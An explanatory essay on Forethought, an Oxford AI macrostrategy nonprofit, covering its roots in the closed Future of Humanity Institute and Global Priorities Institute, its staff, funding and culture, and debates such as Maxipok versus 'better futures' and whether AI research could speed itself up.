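# Forethought's place among Oxford's successors to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute

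## What were FHI and GPI, and where did their work go when they closed?

Forethought is a small research nonprofit in Oxford. Its paper *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* describes the group's subject as the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, meaning AI systems much more capable than humans. Forethought began in mid-2024, a few months after the University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and a year before another Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), closed. It calls its field "AI macrostrategy", which is FHI's term, and one of its four founders, the philosopher William MacAskill, did research at GPI.

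### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with enough money for three years. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough traces that money to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which went to Bostrom. The fullest insider history is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, admits that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

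Bostrom put philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists in one office and tried to shield them from ordinary academic duties. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual journals. Sandberg describes a cycle that FHI repeated with one topic after another. Researchers picked a neglected question, showed that progress was possible, drew other people in, and handed the topic on once work on it could continue without them. The ethics of human enhancement came first, partly because the European Union would fund it. By about 2010 the staff had decided that enhancement mattered less than artificial intelligence and global catastrophes, and most of them moved on. Bostrom was by then writing a book on threats to humanity, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*.

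Behind the changing topics lay a few ideas that FHI helped to develop. An existential risk is a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because the wellbeing of people not yet born counts as much as that of people alive now. Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste*, from 2003, connects the two. Suppose that value adds up across lives, and that the universe holds enough energy and matter for an enormous number of good ones. Every year of delay in reaching those resources then wastes some of them, which looks like a reason to hurry. But a catastrophe that ended humanity would forfeit everything, while even a long delay costs only a sliver of the total. Someone who accepts the premises should therefore care far more about safety than speed. (Someone who doesn't think value adds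 up in this way can stop at the first step.)

Macrostrategy, the research programme that follows from taking such arguments seriously, is the study of which large-scale developments most affect humanity's long-run prospects and what people can do about them now. Much of FHI's work was a search for what Bostrom called crucial considerations, facts or arguments that would overturn one's view of which course of action is best. Sandberg compares finding one to noticing that the map is upside down. FHI assumed that people could study these matters with some rigour and get answers that bear on decisions, and Sandberg presents the institute as also testing that assumption.

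FHI was short of money for its first decade. By Sandberg's figures, it received a little over £4 million up to 2016 from the Oxford Martin School (the vehicle for Martin's gift), the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors. Amlin's share paid for research on insurance risk, which was never a natural fit for FHI. Then Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant came from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. The grants gave FHI the freedom to start a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students. Sandberg counts about 40 staff at FHI's peak, just before the pandemic, while Bostrom puts the peak at about 50. They may have counted interns, summer fellows and visitors differently.

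FHI left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent, so it did not close for lack of a willing funder. Sandberg gives no exact figure, but he blames the underspending on the faculty's limited capacity to process hires and the freezes it later imposed.

### How FHI ended

Starting in 2020, the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, though the institute negotiated occasional exceptions. Staff left as their contracts ran out, and by June 2022, Ough reports, the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In late 2023, according to FHI's closing statement, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of those who remained. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

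Sandberg's explanation is "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI's administrators had a joke unit of measurement, the Oxford, equal to the 308 emails it took them to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also blames FHI itself, writing that it invested too little in university politics, misjudged several times how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and kept an informal structure that it had outgrown.

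The university has said very little about closing FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research, that it had decided to close FHI as a result, and that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work. Ough sent detailed questions and received the same statement. The faculty's chair since 2018, under whom several FHI staff thought relations had worsened, declined to comment.

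The case against FHI has to be pieced together from people near it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once worked there, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough's examples are petty: staff used Gmail where the university wanted Outlook, travelled without filing risk assessments, and forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, leaving the faculty with the bill. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, saw a deeper problem: philosophers at Oxford valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. FHI had also become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy asked the vice-chancellor to grant the institute more autonomy, and FHI staff told Ough that this was badly received. Ough's is the best outside account, but he relies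 heavily on former FHI staff, and his magazine, *Asterisk*, discloses that it takes money from Open Philanthropy.

Public criticism of Bostrom is the other possible cause. In January 2023 he learned that Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, had found an email Bostrom had written in 1996, at the age of 23. In it he asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he spelled out a slur in describing how others would hear the claim. Bostrom published the email with an apology, which some of his colleagues thought insensitive. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. The university suspended Bostrom and investigated. That August it told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. FHI had also suffered by association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire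 whose promised giving had excited longtermists until his business collapsed in fraud in autumn 2022.

Neither scandal can have started the decline, because the freeze came about two years before either. It is harder to say whether the email affected the final decision. Within months of the inquiry's end, the faculty chose not to renew the contracts. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had played a part, and that it denied any connection and said it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him. It has never publicly explained why the faculty imposed the freeze, or why rescue plans such as a transfer to the Faculty of Physics failed. FHI staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging that transfer, but this is unconfirmed.

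### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI worked on related questions in a more conventional way. Global priorities research is academic work, mainly in philosophy and economics, on how to do the most good with limited resources, and GPI aimed to get universities to take it up. GPI gives 2018 as its founding year, and the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* entry dates its formal opening to January 2018. According to a reader's comment under a post by Vivalt, GPI's second director, the founding director, Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, held the post from 2017, so she may have started work before the formal opening.

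GPI wrote for academic journals, which FHI had little patience for. It ran a working paper series open to outside scholars, held 20 academic workshops, and brought early-career researchers to Oxford on summer fellowships. Its best-known argument is in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill. Ough points out that the paper cites Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, so at least one documented line of thought runs from Bostrom to GPI. The two institutes' work also overlapped. Both list the book *Moral Uncertainty*, by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and FHI's Toby Ord, among their publications, and both claim a paper on economic growth and existential risk that Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on as an intern at FHI. GPI also employed people who criticized the institutes' shared assumptions. David Thorstad, for example, published papers there arguing against the claim that reducing existential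 risk has astronomical value and against the hypothesis that AI will improve itself explosively.

Before GPI closed, it was already moving some way towards Forethought's subject. The economist Eva Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she planned to add more empirical economics, expand into psychology and see what GPI could contribute on AI. GPI's final publication list has whole sections on AI risk and on digital minds, a topic which concerns whether software could have experiences or interests that matter morally.

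From 2021 the two institutes also shared Trajan House, a former school on Mill Street in Oxford, with the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other nonprofits. Ord and MacAskill helped to start effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The tenants had a common lunch room so that people from different organisations would run into each other, but university rules barred FHI's staff from using the building's nap room.

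FHI and GPI also shared a main funder, Open Philanthropy. It gave GPI £2 million to start, according to the EA Forum, and two private donors pledged another £2 million. Open Philanthropy later recommended £2,065,000 for operating costs, and then two further grants totalling £2,395,000. Its support for GPI comes to at least £6.46 million, not counting a grant of August 2022.

When Ough wrote about FHI, he cited GPI as a comparable institute that had survived under the same faculty because it was "less zany" and easier for academics to understand. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI. Its farewell page gives the date but no reason, and no public explanation from the university has been found. GPI may have run short of money, or the faculty may have been less willing to host such institutes after FHI, but the record supports neither guess. The grants show that a funder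 was still paying some time after February 2023, but not whether it was still paying in 2025.

### Where the people and programmes went

FHI's largest team left before the institute closed. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that should steer how people build and use AI. The programme grew into FHI's biggest team and in 2021 became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI said at the time that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role and the university would not let him hold both posts. Both accounts can be true, and both involve university rules. GovAI at first stayed in Trajan House with FHI and GPI. It has since moved to London, where it opened a new office in June 2025. Dafoe is now director of frontier safety and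 governance at Google DeepMind and, like the former FHI engineer Eric Drexler, remains a GovAI affiliate.

Bostrom has left Oxford University and runs a nonprofit called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Judging by its name, it has as good a claim to be continuing FHI's central programme as Forethought does. Sandberg is at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. His profile there, *Anders Sandberg*, describes interests in the very long-term future and in improbable but enormous risks, much the same as he had at FHI. Stuart Armstrong, one of FHI's first technical AI safety researchers, co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI. Jan Leike, who was at FHI early in his career, later led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI and then joined its rival Anthropic.

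GPI's people are harder to trace. The institute lists fourteen university placements for its predoctoral fellows in economics, from Berkeley to Zurich, but gives no such list for its philosophers and psychologists. Vivalt had come on leave from the University of Toronto, and some of GPI's other economists also held posts elsewhere. GPI offers a mailing list for news of any future effort that continues its mission, which suggests that it had no successor arranged when it closed.

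Some of the work stayed inside the university, as the spokesperson had predicted. The Oxford Martin School, which funded FHI's first years, now has an AI Governance Initiative. Michael Osborne, whom Sandberg counts among FHI's staff, is one of its co-directors, and its researchers include Ben Garfinkel, who led GovAI when it became independent. The initiative's *Dr Toby Ord* lists Ord as a senior researcher there and a member of GovAI's board, and Forethought's *Toby Ord* lists him as a research affiliate of Forethought.

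## How did Forethought begin, and what did it take from the two institutes?

Forethought's name is older than the organisation. In December 2018 MacAskill announced the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, a project that the Centre for Effective Altruism was incubating to complement GPI. While GPI ran its programmes in Oxford, the foundation would support academics anywhere who worked on the same questions, above all whether people should give priority to the very long-run future. It welcomed both critics and defenders of that idea.

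Forethought's first programme offered master's and doctoral students in philosophy and economics £5,000 a year, a yearly gathering in Oxford and a chance to apply for full funding of their degrees. Forethought also planned larger research grants and offered to save GPI's staff time and advise them on strategy. MacAskill directed the first team of four, with Laura Pomarius as assistant director and Aron Vallinder and Philip Trammell as research fellows in philosophy and economics respectively. They wanted £1.5 million for two years and had raised £450,000.

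They also meant to set up the Forethought Foundation as an independent UK charity in 2019, but the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* entry describes it as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The entry dates the foundation's closure to 2024, citing MacAskill's website and a LinkedIn page, and gives no reason for it.

### A new organisation under the old name

In mid-2024 four people started a different project with what remained of the Forethought Foundation: MacAskill; Max Dalton, a former executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism; Tom Davidson, who had written reports on how soon and how fast AI might advance; and Amrit Sidhu-Brar, who runs operations. The founders say in their launch post, which the EA Forum's *Forethought* entry dates to 11 March 2025, that the project began as a pile of Google documents, which led to a series of seminars and then an organisation.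 They built it out of the foundation to get the administration going, and kept the name because they had considered about 500 others and liked none of them better. Traces of the foundation remain on Forethought's *Thank you* page for people who have submitted a reference, which still directs questions to Pomarius.

Forethought and the Forethought Foundation share MacAskill, a name and some administrative arrangements. The Foundation mainly paid academics to study how to do the most good, whereas Forethought employs its own researchers, who concentrate on AI and write for specialists in think tanks, companies and government. Forethought's *About us* page gives its legal form as a non-profit company, and no university backs it.

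Forethought's founders promised to keep it small. In October 2025 it had nine people, six of them researchers. A year later its *About us* page listed 13 staff, and by November 2026 Forethought listed 14. The November count is close to the lower of two plans in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), which projected the equivalent of about 13 full-time staff on a basic budget and 16 on a larger one. The number of researchers did not change between October and November 2026, as Linch Zhang joined and Avi Parrack, whom the *ForeWord* newsletter describes as a former researcher, left. The additional person was Jessica McCurdy, Head of Foundry.

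What the Foundry does is unclear, because the team page gives only McCurdy's title. The name suggests a place for starting new projects. Forethought talked in its fundraiser about exploring new areas where it could find excellent people, but any link between that plan and the Foundry is a guess. The fellows' role is only slightly clearer. The team page had a heading for visiting scholars in October, and by November it had one for fellows instead. Forethought had invited applications for visits of three to twelve months in autumn 2025, so the fellows are probably temporary researchers, unlike the permanent staff with the title of research fellow. Forethought's staff also mentor outsiders through MATS, a separate training programme.

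### Who came from FHI and GPI

MacAskill is the only member of Forethought staff confirmed to have held a post at GPI. *Nonprofits*, on his own website, lists him as GPI's cofounder and a senior research fellow, 2017–2025, and as director of the Forethought Foundation from 2018 to 2024. The GPI dates could be the institute's lifespan, so they don't establish when he stopped working there. *William MacAskill*, an entry in the online company directory The Org, gives 2024 as the end of his associate professorship at Oxford. That fits with Forethought beginning the same year, though a directory is weak evidence.

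More people came from FHI, and most of them were involved in its two-year programme for young researchers, the Research Scholars Programme. Cotton-Barratt (2020) introduced himself in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, as the person running it. Max Daniel, who chairs Forethought, was in its first cohort and then helped manage it, according to his EA Forum profile. He was also MacAskill's chief of staff for the book *What We Owe the Future* and, according to Forethought's *Max Daniel* profile, worked at the Forethought Foundation. Rose Hadshar was a project manager at FHI, according to Forethought's *Rose Hadshar* profile, and the Future of Life Institute's *Rose Hadshar* page names the Research Scholars Programme as the project. Fin Moorhouse was a research scholar at FHI, presumably on the same programme, and worked extensively with Toby Ord, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Fin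 Moorhouse* page. None of these profiles gives dates for the FHI jobs.

Of these four, only Hadshar is now on the staff. Moorhouse was still at Forethought in April 2026, when Harvard's Berkman Klein Center described him as a research fellow there, but he was no longer on the staff list by October. Forethought's profile of Owen Cotton-Barratt lists him as a research consultant and credits him with at least six pieces between January and April 2026.

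Ord, a research fellow at FHI according to the University of Oxford, is a research affiliate of Forethought. A Forethought staff member said in October 2025 that outsiders probably do not realise how involved Ord and Cotton-Barratt are. Eric Drexler is less closely tied to Forethought, whose *Careers* page mentions him as an example of the outside researchers it collaborates with. Sandberg's report has a picture of him at an FHI seminar on the limits of technological progress in May 2012.

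It is unclear whether Dalton worked at FHI. The Org's *Max Dalton* entry lists it among the places where he was a researcher, but Forethought's *Max Dalton* profile does not mention it. Neither does his own summary on the EA Forum, where he recalls only having done "some mediocre global priorities research". He may have had a short or junior role that he leaves out, but this is unconfirmed.

Only two of Forethought's 14 staff, MacAskill and Hadshar, are confirmed to have been at either institute. The senior FHI researchers who are involved with Forethought are affiliates and collaborators.

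### What Forethought copied and what it changed

In March 2025, the founders named FHI and Open Philanthropy's in-house Worldview Investigations team, which researched the large questions behind its grantmaking, as their two models. They did not mention GPI, which was still open. Forethought's *Donate* page now lists GPI with the other two as organisations that no longer exist and whose efforts inspire Forethought. GPI may have been added only because it closed, and Forethought's working habits draw much more on FHI than on GPI.

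Sandberg ends his history of FHI with advice for anyone who wants to start a similar institute. There is no evidence that Forethought's founders used this advice, but it is useful for assessing what they built. He also quotes an FHI member who doubted that any template would work, because FHI depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. An administrator who copied the structure without them, the member thought, would have a "cargo cult". But the member also thought the culture had spread through effective altruism and the rationalist community (people, many of them online, who try to reason better). Several of Forethought's founders and staff come from those communities.

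FHI hired people on contracts of two or three years because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. This let it take a chance on unusual candidates and let their contracts lapse if they didn't work out. Sandberg guesses that about 30% got an extension, and he thinks the insecurity filtered out careerists. An independent employer has less need for short contracts. Forethought can try people out on short visits, and its benefits (33 days of leave, a generous pension match, 14 weeks of parental leave at full pay) seem designed to make staff stay.

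Forethought has the freedom over credentials that FHI wanted when hiring. Oxford's rules rarely let FHI hire senior staff from disciplines other than philosophy. The university's preference for conventional academic careers also stopped FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups, and Sandberg advises any successor to avoid such constraints. Forethought asked for no particular credentials in its 2025 hiring round. Its profile of Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote some of its main papers, mentions a bachelor's degree but no doctorate.

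Of Forethought's practices, its seminars most closely resemble FHI's. FHI held very few planning meetings; most were for discussing ideas, often informally. Sandberg calls the whiteboards in its old seminar room the "shared brains of FHI", and staff missed them after the move to Trajan House. Forethought holds weekly seminars on Tuesdays in three formats: working through a confusing idea at a whiteboard, commenting on a draft at the same time, and talking with an outside researcher. It tries to keep the other days free for research. Unlike FHI, it has a second base, in a shared office in Berkeley. It also allows remote work, though it likes remote staff to visit Oxford about once a quarter.

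Forethought differs most from FHI in its management. FHI gave plans and hierarchy as little weight as it could. Sandberg admits this sometimes backfired, and concludes that a growing organisation needs more structure, provided it is flexible. Forethought has a chief of staff, separate grades for senior and junior researchers, and a director who manages most of the staff and gives them weekly feedback. Senior fellows set their own direction, while junior fellows start by collaborating with them and spend 20% to 50% of their time on their own ideas. Forethought also employs Stefan Torges to get companies and policymakers to act on its findings.

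In principle, Forethought's researchers choose their own topics and may publish views that colleagues reject. FHI valued the same freedom, but in its early years it took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. The limits at Forethought are less strict. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher who joined in about autumn 2024, wrote a year later that she had chosen nearly all her projects herself but felt drawn towards ones she expected her colleagues to approve of.

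### What independence costs

Vaintrob found no bureaucracy at Forethought, and problems she reported got fixed if they mattered. FHI, by comparison, lost the ability to update its own website in 2022. But a university also gives a research group things that a small company cannot.

Forethought does not offer degrees or academic posts. One of its researchers warned applicants that it does not train people for a particular career track or teach them as a doctoral programme would, though it gives them time and support to learn on their own.

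Another is respectability. In a 2018 poem about FHI, which Sandberg reprints, Bostrom suggests that Oxford is a good place for odd ideas because its own oddity keeps them "shielded from ridicule". Forethought also takes strange ideas seriously as a matter of principle, but it has to earn its readers' tolerance for them.

The more practical loss is regular peer review. Forethought publishes mainly on its own website, after comments from colleagues and outsiders, and only occasionally in academic journals. GPI chose to publish mainly in journals, and even FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, partly because its funders and hosts expected them.

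In response to Forethought's fundraising page on the site Manifund, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, a reader called Serhat objected that the conclusions of several papers are stronger than their evidence supports. Serhat pointed out that in the paper on whether AI research could accelerate itself, one estimate of the returns to research effort runs from 0.8 to 2.4, a range that includes the threshold at which the model predicts an explosion. Serhat also asked what finding would persuade Forethought that a major part of its agenda was wrong. Peer review would not settle the complaint, because journal referees could not supply data about events that have not happened. But referees could make an author justify drawing a firm conclusion from a wide estimate, and Forethought has to arrange that scrutiny for itself. On the same page, Forethought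 lists missing a crucial consideration and choosing the wrong frame among its most likely causes of failure, and says it relies on outside feedback and a critical internal culture to catch such mistakes.

Because it is independent, Forethought also has to keep raising money. In late 2025 it had enough for about another year. At the end, by contrast, FHI had money it could not spend.

### Whether the staff think too much alike

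Forethought's internal culture can help catch mistakes only if someone on the staff is inclined to notice them, and in October 2025 Vaintrob doubted that the staff's views were varied enough. She argued that much of the work rests on a few people's picture of how advanced AI will behave, and that colleagues borrow parts of that picture without always checking that the parts fit together. She thought the staff were stronger in analytic philosophy, economic modelling and the generalist research common in effective altruism than in machine learning, physics, cognitive science or hands-on policy. She also thought they were quick to look for solvable problems when it might be better to stay confused for longer.

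Her account was a recruitment post that Dalton had asked her to help with and had read in draft, so her praise for the management and the company is somewhat less credible. Her criticism is more credible because it could have put applicants off, and others on the staff backed parts of it. A researcher who had arrived six weeks earlier worried about an echo chamber. Another feared that the culture could become too insular and wanted applicants from law, physics and political science.

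A colleague replied that most of the team do hold similar views about AI, but mainly because they reached them independently. MacAskill, who did not want people to think of Forethought as his organisation, said the staff disagree on subjects including the risk of an AI takeover, whether to pause AI development and whether there are objective moral truths. Everyone in these disputes already expects AI to transform the world. One staff member said they would be very excited to have a colleague who did not believe in an intelligence explosion at all, but another thought working every day with people whose basic assumptions were so different would be frustrating and unproductive.

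## Which research questions did Forethought inherit, and which did it change?

FHI or GPI had already worked on most of Forethought's topics, but Forethought's staff expect AI to transform the world soon and want to answer these questions before it does. Forethought disagrees with FHI about how much matters besides avoiding catastrophe, and with one GPI philosopher about whether an intelligence explosion is plausible.

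### Superintelligence, digital minds and space

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concentrated on how people could keep control of an AI much more capable than themselves. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from the same prospect but reject what they call the "all or nothing" view, that humanity either fails to align AI and loses power for good or succeeds and the AI solves everything else. They think a rapid transition would bring many hard-to-reverse decisions, which they call grand challenges. These include AI takeover, engineered pathogens, drone swarms, a seizure of power by whoever controls the AI (the subject of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*), the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

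Forethought bases its case for urgency on growth rates. In March 2025 it estimated that the cost of running an AI system of a given ability was falling about 10-fold each year, and that the stock of chips for running AI was growing 2.5-fold. At those rates, the number of AI "researchers" could grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Forethought calculates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take a 600-fold rise in total research effort. In its conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, but research effort still rises about ten million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. That leaves plenty of room for delays from slow experiments and scarce equipment. However, even this scenario assumes that algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient every year for ten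 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that an aligned superintelligence could deal with some of the other challenges, such as nanotechnology, when they arrive, but they think that some chances to act will close early. For example, if two rival powers don't know which of them will build superintelligence first, each might gladly swap a 20% chance of controlling everything for a guaranteed 20% share, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that deal.

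The debt to FHI here is partly documented. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ord's book *The Precipice* and Bostrom's talk on crucial considerations, but not Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One of their grand challenges is that society might ignore new crucial considerations that AI uncovers.

Forethought's documented link on digital minds is to GPI. Adam Bales's GPI paper *Against Willing Servitude* argues that designing AI with moral status to serve people willingly would violate its autonomy. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite him, and they worry that companies will train AI to express a preference for servitude because it is convenient. At FHI, Carl Shulman and Bostrom had argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people could create minds able to get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. That essay is not in MacAskill and Moorhouse's reference list, so it shares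 only a topic with their work.

Forethought's contribution is mostly a list of legal questions, such as whether a digital being should be able to own property, make contracts, sue, or choose to be switched off. Giving every copy of an AI a vote would hand power to whichever AI copied itself fastest. Rights might give AI systems less reason to seize power, or they might make a takeover easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend researching which rights are desirable before anyone pushes for as many as possible.

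Space settlement is the question Forethought inherited most directly from FHI. At FHI, Sandberg worked for years on *Grand Futures*, a book about what a civilisation could physically achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't cite it, but they do cite *Eternity in Six Hours*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong and Sandberg on how a civilisation could spread between galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that less than a minute of the Sun's output could launch ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light. They then consider what this means for governance. If a star system is easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first may keep it indefinitely, so they want a treaty requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. They expected major new agreements on space by about 2027.

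### From avoiding catastrophe to improving the future

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* argued that safety matters far more than speed. He later condensed the idea into a rule called Maxipok, which says that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Better Futures* series challenges the rule, but the challenge is older than Forethought. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill said the series had taken about eight years, which puts its origin around 2017. The philosopher Nick Beckstead had proposed an adjustment to Bostrom's argument in 2013, and Bostrom had replied.

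*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) sets out the model at the core of the series, in which the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. S is the probability of surviving this century without a catastrophe that makes the future almost worthless. F is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the best feasible future.

Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, figures that MacAskill calls close to his own views in *Introducing Better Futures*. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain raises it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Leaving survival at 80% but making the surviving future as good as possible raises it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain. The ratio depends heavily on the starting figures, as the pairs that MacAskill and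 Trammell use show:

| Chance of survival (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

They also borrow an argument from an earlier essay by Trammell, *Which World Gets Saved*. In one example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run. The future they saved is then worth an expected 1.9% of the best feasible future, rather than the 10% they would have assumed beforehand.

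None of this shows whether anyone can improve the future. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view. Warnings about extinction can appeal to people's desire to stay alive, but hardly anyone cares how distant galaxies are used. An individual funder can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, while rights for AI require legislation and perhaps treaties. Work on a new field may also not produce results before superintelligence arrives.

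MacAskill and Trammell reply with an example from FHI's own history. Not long ago, there was almost nowhere to work on AI takeover except FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another early AI safety group, and MacAskill and Trammell doubted that such work could achieve much. Research and new organisations proved them wrong, and they expect the same to happen again. The example is fair but selective, because they mention two fields that made progress, AI safety and biosecurity, and none that stalled.

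They conclude that the problem of a mediocre future and the problem of not surviving are "in the same ballpark", but their own rough numbers support a stronger case for improving the future. They guess that the problem of a mediocre future is about 100 times as large, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. They say the differences in neglect and tractability roughly cancel, which would leave the factor of 100 in size. Their caution seems right, since tractability is the figure they are least certain about.

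A more philosophical objection concerns the scale itself. Many people would say that a world of a hundred billion free and happy people is already close to as good as a future could be. They might set F at 90%. With S still at 80%, making survival certain would then add 0.18, more than twice the 0.08 added by making the future perfect.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026) admit that a ceiling on value is intuitive, but give two main replies. The first draws on *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024), which shows that, under certain circumstances, theories that don't just add up value across lives have the same practical implications as theories that do. If the universe already holds an enormous number of lives, anything people on Earth can do changes the total only slightly, and over a small change a curve is nearly a straight line.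 The second reply is that suffering seems to have no matching floor; a hell ten times as large, for example, looks about ten times as bad. If goodness has a ceiling and badness has no floor, even a tiny chance of an enormous hell could make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which is contrary to what Bostrom wanted. These are good reasons not to rely on a ceiling to defend Maxipok, though they don't prove that value has no ceiling.

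MacAskill and Assadi argue against Maxipok with an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also make all future civilisation 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian rule. If a future with neither extinction nor that government is worth 1, accepting the risk has an expected value of 0.99 and forming the government has a value of 0.95. Following Maxipok would still mean forming the government, because the principle covers only what they call its "existential impact" (+0.01) and not its "trajectory impact" (−0.05).

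Maxipok would still be good advice if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. Bostrom had suggested something like this, because many sufficiently good civilisations might move towards the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi doubt it. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and still not pursue it. Groups with different values could also divide up space, leaving the future's total value anywhere between the extremes. They also think that "lock-in", in which civilisation enters a state it will almost certainly never leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction.

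One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum summary of the paper, objected that Maxipok is a heuristic, so a counterexample can't refute it. Bostrom himself had called it at best a rule of thumb. The commenter wanted practical guidance on finding something better before giving it up. Another commenter pointed out that rival governments can agree not to end the world much more easily than they can agree on which values to lock in. Both points are strong, because the world-government case shows that Maxipok can fail but not how often.

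The first commenter also suggested that most lock-ins that steer civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of its potential value, which would make them existential catastrophes. The definition of catastrophe affects the 36-fold figure too. FHI's concept of existential risk always included more than extinction, such as permanent global tyranny. In MacAskill and Trammell's model, a catastrophe has to bring the future's value within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so a future worth 5% of the best feasible counts as survival. Someone using Bostrom's looser definition could call the same future a catastrophe and move much of the 0.72 to the other side of the comparison. Forethought and FHI therefore disagree partly about how much value must be lost before an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe.

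The remaining disagreement is about whether anything other than extinction has predictable effects over such long periods. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, has a strong intuition that the effects of most actions fade within centuries, while extinction is permanent. MacAskill replied that AI takeover would usually not prevent a long future, because AI would still spread to the stars and the human species would probably continue. He gave a chance below 1% that an event by 2100 would stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a chance above 50% that one would meaningfully change the long-term value of its civilisation. One reader disputed his premise and thought extinction was the most likely result of a takeover. Another, Ben Millwood, argued that if settling space makes humanity permanently safe from extinction,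 it may also make ideas and social structures permanent.

Longtermists' priorities seem to be moving in Forethought's direction, though the evidence is limited. MacAskill surveyed 16 people at a summit in February 2026, and they ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, just ahead of misaligned AI. AI wellbeing and rights came seventh of nine, and space governance came last.

### Whether AI research could speed itself up

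GPI also produced one of the most direct challenges to Forethought's central premise. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers did not supply it. He gives several reasons for doubt: good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, one step that AI cannot speed up can hold back the whole process, growth eventually runs into physical limits, and large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in what computers can do.

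In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI could accelerate its own progress without more chips. Much of their answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If twice the effort makes AI software four times as efficient, r is 2.

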